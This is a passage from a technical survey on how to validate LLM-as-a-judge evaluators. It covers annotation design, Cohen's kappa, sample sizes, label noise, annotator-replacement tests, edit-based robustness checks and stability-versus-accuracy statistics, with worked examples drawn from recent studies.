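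Chen and colleagues took more precautions in their study of edited sentences. Their three annotators compared an original sentence with an edited version and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. The annotators didn't know which sentence was the original, what sort of edit to expect or any model's judgement of the pair. They saw edits meant to change the claim and edits meant to preserve it mixed together. They also had to quote the words that overclaimed, so that someone else could later see what a disagreement was about.

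Adjudication turns several people's labels into one. A common method is to have two people label everything and a third decide where they disagree. Chen and colleagues had planned to do this, but instead all three annotators labelled all 478 items independently, and the majority decided. One annotator thought that adding a descriptive phrase to a noun changed what a sentence claimed, and marked a change in 32 of 46 such items. The other two almost never did. Arbitration would probably have hidden this pattern, because the disagreements would have looked unrelated.

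More labellers help if their mistakes are independent, but voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. If each labeller is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%.

### Holding out questions and source models

A random split of the items usually puts responses to the same question on both sides. The evaluator, or the person tuning its prompt, can then learn facts about the question that make the test easier. Assigning whole questions to one side or the other prevents this. Chen and colleagues grouped related items this way when they trained simple predictors on public labels, because a predictor could otherwise identify a source document and reproduce its labels.

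An evaluator can also learn which model tends to write the better answers, as in the earlier case where a strong model wrote every winner and a weak one wrote every loser. Chen and colleagues examined a dataset that labelled each text by the role it was generated to fill. A predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs. Even if these labels are all correct, near-perfect agreement with them would not show whether an evaluator can judge the content.

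Holding out all the responses from some source models helps to detect this problem. Suppose a developer has 200 questions, each answered by five models, which makes 1,000 responses. The developer could train the evaluator or choose its prompt on 150 questions and four models, leaving three kinds of test item:

| Test items | Number | What a drop in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar models | 200 | The evaluator has learned particular questions |
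| Familiar questions, new model | 150 | The evaluator has learned particular models' habits |
| New questions, new model | 50 | Either, or both |

The 50 items that are new in both respects are the closest to what the evaluator will score in use, but a developer who expects to rely on its accuracy on them should collect more. Accuracy will also fall if the new model's responses are harder to judge, so developers should compare how often experts agree on those responses with how often they agree on the others.

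The mix of source models should also match how the evaluator will be used. Ranking chatbots compares answers from different models, while best-of-N selection compares answers from one model, which are often close in quality. An evaluator's accuracy on pairs with an obvious winner poorly predicts its accuracy on close ones.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator and the expert label match. It can be high even for an evaluator that has learned nothing. If experts label 90% of responses acceptable and an evaluator accepts every response, agreement is 90%.

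Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each side uses each label. The gold label is "accept" for 90% of responses and the judge accepts 100%, so the two would agree by chance on accepting 0.9 × 1 = 90% of responses and on rejecting 0.1 × 0 = 0%. This makes *p*ₑ 0.9, so the numerator is zero and κ is 0.

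Suppose another judge correctly accepts 85 of the 90 acceptable responses in a batch of 100, and correctly rejects 5 of the 10 bad ones. It also agrees with the labels 90% of the time. But it accepts 90 responses in total, so *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

Kappa has a weakness too, because its value depends on how common each label is. If a judge correctly labels 90% of acceptable responses and 90% of bad ones, its κ is 0.80 when half the responses are acceptable. When 90% are acceptable, its κ is 0.59, although the judge is equally accurate on each type of response. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case. Their annotators agreed 97.6% of the time that making a sentence more formal left its claim unchanged. But because nearly every label was "same", chance agreement was about 96%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.324.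 A rule based on kappa would have excluded one of their clearest sets of items, so they based their minimum standard on raw agreement.

It is therefore best to report the share of good responses the judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects, along with kappa and the mix of labels. A kappa from a balanced test set isn't directly comparable with one from a lopsided set.

For ordered labels, such as scores from 1 to 5, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The quadratic version penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so a one-point miss on this scale counts a sixteenth as much as confusing 1 with 5.

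### How many items to label

The standard error of an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* independent items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90% agreement on 400 items, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 87% to 93%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels, so with only 100 items it would be about twice as wide, from 84% to 96%.

Measuring how well a judge catches rare failures requires a larger sample. If 10% of responses are bad, a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 bad ones. If the judge catches 20 of them, its estimated catch rate is 50%, give or take 15 points. Developers who care mainly about missed errors should add extra bad responses to the sample, then reweight the results if they also want an overall accuracy figure.

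The formula assumes independent items. If the 400 items are ten responses to each of 40 questions, a judge that misunderstands a question may misjudge all ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same question, the 400 items carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval grows to nearly 6 points either way. The usual solution is to resample whole questions when estimating the interval. Huang and colleagues did something similar for their 892 checks of scientific validity, which came from only 135 submitted formulas.

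It helps to compare two judges on the same items, because only the items that exactly one judge gets right affect the difference in their accuracy. If there are 40 such items out of 400 and they split 24 to 16, one judge leads by 2 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 5, so the result doesn't show which judge is better.

### What errors in the labels do

If the labels are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items, a perfect evaluator will agree with them 90% of the time. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong. If its errors are independent of the labellers', this happens 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time.

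An evaluator that has learned the labellers' mistakes can do much better.

| Evaluator | Truly correct | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors independent of the labellers' | 95% | 86% |
| Copies all the labellers' errors | 90% | 100% |
| Copies them and adds its own on another 5% of items | 85% | 95% |

Ranking these evaluators by agreement would put the flawless one third and the least accurate one second. Adding test items would only measure this wrong ranking more precisely. An evaluator trained on the same people's labels is especially likely to copy their errors, even if the test items are new to it.

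If the errors are independent and a share *q* of labels is correct, the evaluator's accuracy is (agreement + *q* − 1)/(2*q* − 1). With 86% agreement and *q* = 0.90, this gives 95%. The estimate is sensitive to *q*, falling to 93% if 92% of the labels are correct and rising to 97% if 88% are. The formula is also badly wrong for an evaluator that copies the labels' errors, giving an accuracy of 112.5% for the third evaluator in the table. An impossible result like this is a warning, but a moderate amount of copying would give a believable estimate that was too high.

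Experts should recheck the items on which the evaluator and the labels disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, without knowing which are which. Rechecking only the disagreements works well for the evaluator with independent errors. This evaluator disagrees with the labels on 14% of items, and if the experts settle all of these correctly, only 0.5% of labels remain wrong. But the evaluator that copies every error has no disagreements to recheck, so its agreement stays at 100%. In a random sample of its agreements, experts would find about one in ten labels wrong.

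### Comparing the evaluator with the experts

Since experts disagree with each other, a common standard is whether an evaluator agrees with experts about as well as they agree among themselves. Huang and colleagues used this standard for their benchmark of scientific laws, which relies on three scores from LLM judges: whether a formula is scientifically valid, how much of a hidden law a model has recovered (on a five-level scale), and whether a model can reproduce a published formula from memory.

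For each score, they drew 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's verdicts. Five researchers with scientific training labelled all 135 items, and the majority verdict was the human label.

| Score | Exact agreement, judge and majority | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa between pairs of experts, average and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
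| Structure | 66.7% | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |
| Memorisation | 89% | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |

The kappas for structure are high despite the modest exact agreement because they are quadratically weighted. The judge was within one level of the human label on 98.5% of items.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are good enough to score the benchmark, because each kappa falls within the range for pairs of experts. But the comparison favours the judges, because they were compared with the experts' majority, which is usually more accurate than a single expert, while each expert was compared with other single experts. Suppose five experts are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items, with independent errors. Two of them would agree 82% of the time, but a judge exactly as good as one expert would agree with the majority 89% of the time. A judge that was right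 only 83% of the time would agree with the majority 82% of the time, as often as two experts agree with each other.

A fairer comparison would leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the majority of the rest. Huang and colleagues do report that the judges' kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, similar to the experts' agreement with each other. The result for validity is the least convincing, because the judge only reached the bottom of the experts' range even with the advantage of being compared with the majority.

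Spreading the sample across the judge's verdicts ensured that the experts saw borderline cases. It also kept the labels fairly balanced, which tends to raise kappa, so these figures don't describe the judges' average reliability across the benchmark. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that the judge and the experts share. Such mistakes are probably less of a concern for the structure score, where the experts could see the true hidden law, than for validity, where they had to work through a list of criteria.

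### The alternative annotator test

If no trustworthy gold labels exist, a developer can still test whether a judge could replace one of several human labellers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical method for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The test leaves out Ann and, for each response, compares her label and the judge's label with Ben's and Cara's. Whichever matches better gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. If the judge gets points on 88 out of 100 responses and Ann on 84, their "advantage probabilities" are 0.88 and 0.84.

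Because an LLM is cheaper than a person, the developer chooses a margin, ε, to subtract from the person's score. The judge beats Ann if 0.88 is significantly greater than 0.84 − ε in a paired *t*-test. The *p*-value here is about 0.005 with ε = 0.1, so the judge beats Ann, but it is about 0.23 with ε = 0, so the judge doesn't. The procedure repeats this test for Ben and Cara and corrects for the multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

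Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This count is generous because, with so many combinations, some may pass by luck. A developer who picks the best combination should test it again on fresh items.

The test needs the same people to label all the items, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. Alpha measures agreement, corrects for chance, and works with any number of raters.

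The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is no more than a set margin below the human panel's. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's true alpha must be above 0.56. The margin shrinks for larger panels, where replacing one label matters less. A judge must meet this condition in about 95% of the resamples. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often sufficient. Across 20 datasets and 18 language models, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used the best of five prompts, although choosing the best prompt gives each judge more chances to pass.

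Passing either test shows that a judge preserves the consensus among the labellers, but not that it is correct unless the consensus is. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all make the same mistake on 20 of 100 items and are right about the rest. They agree perfectly, so each gets 100 points. A flawless judge gets only 80 and fails with ε = 0.1, while a judge that copies their mistakes passes. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that their test was good at distinguishing judges better than the labellers from worse ones. But the simulated labels were true labels with random noise added, so their consensus tended towards the truth.

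Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass a test against consensus labels while disagreeing with a smaller group of labellers. They suggest testing the judge against each group's labels separately if that group's views matter.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer for an adjudicator to find. One of three competent annotators thought that descriptive phrases changed a sentence's claim, and the other two disagreed. Chen and colleagues say that their instructions "never answered" this question. They added a rule for future annotators, but instead of applying it to the existing labels, they excluded the affected types of edit from their results.

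Using a single gold label for such items counts one defensible rating as correct and the other as wrong, which can change which judge scores higher. Suppose 80 of 100 items have one defensible rating and 20 have two. Judge A rates all 80 clear items correctly. On the 20 ambiguous items, it chooses the labellers' rating for 10 and the other defensible rating for 10. Judge B gets 8 clear items wrong but chooses the labellers' rating on all 20 ambiguous ones. With a single label per item, A scores 90% and B scores 92%. If either defensible rating counts as correct, A scores 100% and B still scores 92%.

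Adding labellers doesn't solve this, because it only measures more precisely which reading is more popular. A better approach is to let labellers mark every rating they would accept, and count an evaluator as correct if it gives one of them. But if labellers accept both ratings whenever an item is difficult, evaluators will pass whichever rating they give on the items that experts are supposed to settle. Asking labellers for a reason for each rating they accept should make this less likely.

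Some evaluators are meant to capture disagreement among raters, for example in a study of how different people react to a joke. Such an evaluator should predict the spread of ratings, and no single verdict can be correct. A developer should decide before collecting labels whether the task is to predict that spread or to converge on correct judgements.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

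Edit-based tests change one thing in a response at a time, which helps show what an evaluator is responding to in a way that agreement on a fixed set of responses can't. The evaluator's verdict should change if an edit alters the quality it is supposed to judge, but not if the edit alters only layout or wording.

Chen and colleagues applied this to scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some of their edits widened a claim's scope, for example by applying a finding about some cases to all of them. Others kept the scope but strengthened the claim by removing a "may", dropping the conditions of the experiment or adding a word such as "substantially". As controls, they changed the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses.

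One family of language models wrote the edits, a different family checked them, and the judges came from other families. Only the human annotators decided whether an edited sentence claimed more than the original. If a model had decided this, a judge that made the same mistake would have appeared correct. The annotators agreed with each other 85.2% of the time and confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to overstate a claim.

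The controls were harder to build. Only 96 of 190 were kept, mainly because two types that made sentences longer fell below the required 75% agreement. Agreement was low partly because of the dispute about descriptive phrases, and partly because the model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Instructing the model to stop didn't work, but with an automatic filter, the share of these items that annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9%.

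Moving the cut-off between a judge's verdicts can make the judge steadier or more responsive. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for graded scores and, for each of their seven judges, chose a cut-off that kept its verdicts steady on at least 90% of the controls. At these cut-offs, which produced the averages given earlier, the judges responded to just under a third of the overstatements. Responses ranged from 9.3% of the overstatements for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

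All seven judges were better at noticing wider scope than greater strength, by 38.3% to 26.2% on average. They caught 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21.0% of removed hedges. For anyone using a judge to grade research reports, that is a worrying gap, since a missing "may" can be the difference between a reasonable claim and a false one. (The paper's abstract also says that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but Chen and colleagues did not run that experiment.)

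These results probably understate what the best judges can do. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and the test covered only one quality. A judge might also lower its score for an overstated claim, but not by enough to cross the cut-off, and the test would count that as a failure to detect the overstatement.

Dev and colleagues built a harness that automates similar tests for any judge. It can edit a response so that the correct verdict reverses, change its layout, paraphrase it or alter its length, and people can review the edited responses before use. Dev and colleagues tried it with four judges on each of four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, the judges averaged 72.5% to 82.5% on three kinds of layout change but only 50% on reversed verdicts, the score expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. On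 HarmBench, which tests for harmful content, the judges did no better on layout changes (50% to 62%) than on reversed verdicts (63%).

The two projects measure different things, however. Chen and colleagues compare a judge's verdicts before and after an edit, whereas Dev and colleagues compare the verdict after the edit with a target label. A judge that was wrong about the original response therefore also fails the layout test, even if its verdict didn't change. The target labels are also less secure, because Gemini 3 Pro checked most of the edits and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the judges, although human reviewers also looked at these edits.

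The main limitation is sample size, since each test used between 10 and 16 items. If a judge gets 7 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 40% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.75% at spotting violations in agents' transcripts and the other three judges scored 87.5%, a difference of three transcripts. The harness seems useful for finding failures to investigate, but its published percentages are too imprecise for choosing between judges.

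### What surface features alone can predict

An evaluator might also agree with labels because the labels are easy to guess. Chen and colleagues tested this by training deliberately crude predictors on public sets of labels. One saw only the length of each response. Another saw counts of things like punctuation, digits and hedging words. The last saw short runs of characters. Given a pair of responses, the best of them picked the preferred one this often:

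| Label set | Surface predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. (The abstract attributes the range of 55% to 67% to five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses singly and has no result for pairs.)

Attempts to remove one surface cue can introduce another. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench was designed to stop evaluators from succeeding by favouring longer responses. In the released data, choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best, probably because it includes every response in three styles, so style varies independently of quality.

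These figures provide a better baseline than chance. If experts agree with a set of labels 80% of the time and a surface predictor agrees 67% of the time, only 13 points are left to measure whether an evaluator understands the content. The figures don't show that the labels are wrong. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, and the predictors had some access to content because short runs of characters include whole words.

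A developer can learn more from the baseline by splitting the test items according to whether the surface predictor was right. Suppose two judges each agree with the MT-Bench votes about 80% of the time overall. One might agree 80% of the time whether or not the predictor was right. The other might agree 95% of the time where the predictor was right and 50% where it was wrong. The second judge probably relies on many of the same cues as the predictor, so it would be the riskier choice for scoring a policy that can learn to produce them.

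## Measuring stability without mistaking it for correctness

Stability tests are much cheaper than expert labels. A developer runs the judge twice on the same items, perhaps changing something that shouldn't matter, and counts how many verdicts differ. This can reveal some kinds of error without any gold labels. But a judge can pass every stability test and still be wrong about most items.

### What each test varies

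| Test | What the developer changes | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Randomness in how the model generates text |
| Swapped order | Which of two answers comes first | Position, plus randomness |
| Reworded instructions | The prompt's wording but not its meaning | Phrasing, plus randomness |
| Direct scoring against pairwise comparison | Whether the judge scores answers singly or picks the better of two | Format, plus randomness |

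The other tests need repeated runs as a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the input stays the same. If 4% of verdicts change between identical runs and 10% change when two answers swap places, position probably accounts for only about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

Researchers call agreement between identical runs test–retest reliability. Developers often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to 0. This makes repeated verdicts more similar, though not always identical. They also have to turn off caching, or the second run may return stored replies from the first.

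Swapping the order of the two answers gives two statistics. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes, and position bias is the judge's net preference for one position. A judge that favours the first answer on some items and the second on others can have a high flip rate and almost no position bias.

Changing the format seems to affect ties more than preferences. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same answers by pairwise comparison and by direct scoring, then converted the scores into comparisons. The two formats agreed 70% of the time when ties counted, but at least 95% of the time when both produced a winner. When ties counted, direct scoring matched people's verdicts about 60% of the time, against 66% for pairwise comparison. Without ties, both formats matched people about 85% of the time.

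### What self-agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right about a particular item with probability *q*. Two independent runs agree on that item with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals (1 + (2*q* − 1)²)/2. If *A* is the judge's average self-agreement over all items, the average of (2*q* − 1)² is therefore 2*A* − 1. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so the accuracy of a single run must lie between

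(1 − √(2*A* − 1))/2 and (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

| Two runs agree | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 30% | 70% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 98% | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Instability therefore limits the accuracy of a single run, although a majority vote over several runs can exceed that limit. Greater stability raises the maximum possible accuracy and lowers the minimum by the same amount, because a more stable judge could also be more consistently wrong.

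Self-agreement is more informative alongside some gold labels. If a judge is right at least half the time on every item, its accuracy can't be lower than its self-agreement. So a judge whose accuracy is lower than its self-agreement must be wrong more than half the time on some items, and repeating the judging won't fix those errors. A judge can also have such items when its accuracy is higher than its self-agreement. The judge in the earlier worked example was right 62% of the time and agreed with itself 58% of the time, but it was wrong more than half the time on a fifth of the items.

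### Judges that disagree with themselves

Some judges fail even the simplest test of stability. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompt and settings. One task, from the SummaC benchmark, was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. If a judge's answers are split about equally between yes and no, alpha is 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the rate at which the judge agrees with itself. The second column below gives the approximate *A* calculated from this formula. The accuracies are balanced, so consistent and inconsistent summaries count equally.

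| Judge | Two runs agree (approximate) | Single run right | Majority of three right | Right with sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting helped all three judges by one to three points. Each judge was right less often than it agreed with itself, so each tended to give the wrong verdict on some summaries, if the approximation is fair.

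Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling, which makes the verdicts repeatable, hurts performance. This seems too strong, because the drops were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single-run scores. The evidence better supports the claim that turning off sampling made the judges stable without making them more accurate.

The judges were less stable on MT-Bench, where they picked the better of two conversations or declared a tie. Their alphas ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3, the most stable, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Stability also varied with the quality being judged. On a set of news summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored coherence fairly consistently but fluency very inconsistently.

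In preliminary tests with up to ten runs, measured self-agreement barely changed. This is expected, because adding runs gives a more precise estimate of a judge's noise but doesn't reduce the noise.

### Judges that repeat their biases

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons labelled by people), JudgeBench (350 items labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs in which one response is labelled as better). They ran every judge at temperature 0 and, for 17 of them, repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench judgements three to five times with caching off.

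Two judges had test–retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10 on MT-Bench. These were Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125). Comparing them with two other judges shows why it helps to run both tests:

| Judge | Verdicts that change on repeating | Verdicts that change on swapping | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
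| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate, but for different reasons. Qwen's verdicts hardly ever changed unless the answers swapped places, so its flips came from position. Many of MiniMax's verdicts changed even when nothing else did, so much of its flipping was probably noise. More repeats in the same order would make MiniMax's verdicts steadier but would barely change Qwen's. Averaging over both orders would help Qwen.

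Norman and colleagues label test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha in their detailed results, but the values are consistent with their other statistics only if they are plain agreement between runs, so the table treats them that way. Both judges would almost certainly still score above 0.95 after correcting for chance.

The scale of the bias figure is less clear. Norman and colleagues define it as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 0.5. Without ties, this can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B, but the reported figure is 0.192. The difference may reflect how they handled ties, or the figure may be the gap between the two positions' shares of wins. The flip rates don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

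On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly identical test–retest reliability (0.979 and 0.978), but Qwen agreed with the correctness labels 64.5% of the time and Gemini 96.4%. Swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 2.0% of Gemini's.

Stability on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of stability on another. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while its rank by kappa fell from 5th to 20th. All these results come from a single prompt template, and Norman and colleagues disabled or restricted the models' reasoning before the verdict, so the same models might do better in normal use.

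The paper also reports a negligible preference for longer answers, citing a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is weak evidence that the judges have no length bias. A longer answer may be better or worse than a shorter one, so testing for length bias requires holding quality fixed, for example by padding an answer without adding information.

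*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open-weight judges that developers can run on their own computers. Nine people and both judges scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every response three times.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
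| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more self-consistent judge's scores matched people's less closely. The difference in correlation could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49). The difference in distance from people's scores is clearer, because those intervals don't overlap, and much of it comes from LLaMA's tendency to give high scores. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen).

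Tiwari tested only two judges, too few to establish a general relationship between stability and correctness. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three, and ranking them by stability gave the same order as ranking them by correctness. The most stable judge was also the most accurate on SummaC and agreed best with people on MT-Bench. Tiwari's responses also came from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is far weaker than the models that developers now need to judge. Tiwari's study does show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still score responses 23 points too high, at least by the standard of these nine raters.

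### How much of the kappa gap comes from ties

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for all 21 judges. They attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement. But their raw agreement leaves out items that people labelled as ties, and their kappa almost certainly includes them. They describe the labels as A, B or tie, and put chance agreement at about a third, which makes sense only with three labels.

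Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement behind it:

*p*ₒ = κ(1 − *p*ₑ) + *p*ₑ = 0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.674.

Including ties therefore lowers agreement from 84.9% to 67.4%, and correcting for chance lowers it to 51.1. Ties account for about 17.5 points of the 33.8-point gap, and chance correction accounts for about 16.3. If chance agreement were 0.40 instead, ties would account for 14.2 points and chance correction for 19.6.

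Chance correction could not produce the whole gap between 85% agreement and the kappa of about 0.48 that Norman and colleagues say it corresponds to. With chance agreement of a third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. If kappa also left out ties, chance agreement would be about a half and kappa about 0.70.

Earlier results fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. When they included ties, GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench fell from 85% to 66%. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a similar figure of 67.1%. On RewardBench, where the labels contain no ties, Norman and colleagues found an average gap of only about 10 points, and chance correction alone would produce a gap of about 9.

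The gap is large, but on these assumptions roughly half of it comes from comparing different sets of items. The 67% figure is relevant if a judge has to recognise ties. If the judge only has to pick the winner when people see one, the 85% figure is more relevant, and a kappa calculated on the same items would be the fair comparison.

### Why one judge under one prompt can't reveal its own reliability

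Some reliability statistics need only one run. They come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. Zhu shows that these statistics can describe the responses being scored while appearing to describe the judge.

One of them, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures whether the lines of a yes-or-no checklist tend to rank responses in the same way. With *K* lines,

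KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of responses that satisfy line *j* and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. If responses that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises.

Zhu's short science answers each had a ten-line checklist. According to the gold labels, about 55% of the 180 responses with usable verdicts satisfied the average line, and the totals had a variance of about 4.67. The coefficient is therefore about 10/9 × (1 − 10 × 0.55 × 0.45/4.67) = 0.52. More precisely, it was 0.5231 on the error-free gold verdicts and 0.5223 on the verdicts of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong on 4.7% of lines. It would be a mistake to read 0.52 as the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would get the same mediocre rating.

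With only one judge and one prompt, the judge's errors can't be separated from other sources of variation. The data form a table with a row for each response and a column for each checklist line, so the variation can come from differences between responses, differences between lines, or a remainder that neither explains. If the judge is too generous to certain responses, its error looks like a difference between responses, and if it always misreads a certain line, its error looks like a difference between lines. Its other errors become part of the remainder.

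In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a 4.7% error rate could have a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the responses differed in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate had a slightly higher KR-20 (0.457) on a more varied set of responses than a judge with a 10% error rate had on a less varied set (0.451).

The near-perfect match on the real data was partly luck. If Haiku's errors had been independent, they would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but they clustered within responses, which pushed the coefficient back up. The 95% interval for the difference between the judge's coefficient and the gold one was also fairly wide, at about ±0.07.

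Zhu's remedy is to calculate each statistic on the gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. The table also includes two statistics for a test in which a response must meet five of the ten checklist lines to pass. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark with and without measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a much larger set of lines.

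| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Gold verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual pass-or-fail accuracy | 0.928 | 1 |

The flawed judge scored higher than a perfect one on the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy. These statistics have uses, such as checking whether a checklist is long enough, but they don't estimate how often this judge is right.

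A developer with gold labels can measure that directly. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false-accept rate, which is the share of absent statements it credits, and its false-reject rate, which is the share of present statements it misses. For Haiku, these were 10.4% (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and 0.1% (0.0% to 0.3%). A developer could conclude that this judge passes too many responses, which a single reliability coefficient wouldn't show.

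The judge's reply was unusable for 30 of the original 210 responses. Counting these as errors lowers its pass-or-fail accuracy from 92.8% to 79.5%.

Without gold labels, the developer has to vary something about the judge. Zhu proposes giving it the same responses under several paraphrases of the instructions, then splitting the variation into parts due to the responses, the phrasing and everything else. This works even for a judge that never changes its verdict under a fixed prompt. Repeated runs of such a judge would show perfect reliability whatever its accuracy. But Zhu's design uses only three paraphrases, which would give a very imprecise estimate of the variance due to phrasing. In simulations with this kind of judge, the estimate averaged 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.183. Zhu has not yet run the study on a real judge.

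### Item response theory and its reliability threshold

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did vary the prompt in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory, another method from educational testing, estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together. In their version, responses replace students and prompts replace questions. Each judge used an original prompt and three versions altered with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

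The model assumes that the chance of response *j* getting a score of at least *k* under prompt *p* is

1/(1 + exp(−α*ₚ*(θ*ⱼ* − β*ₚₖ*))).

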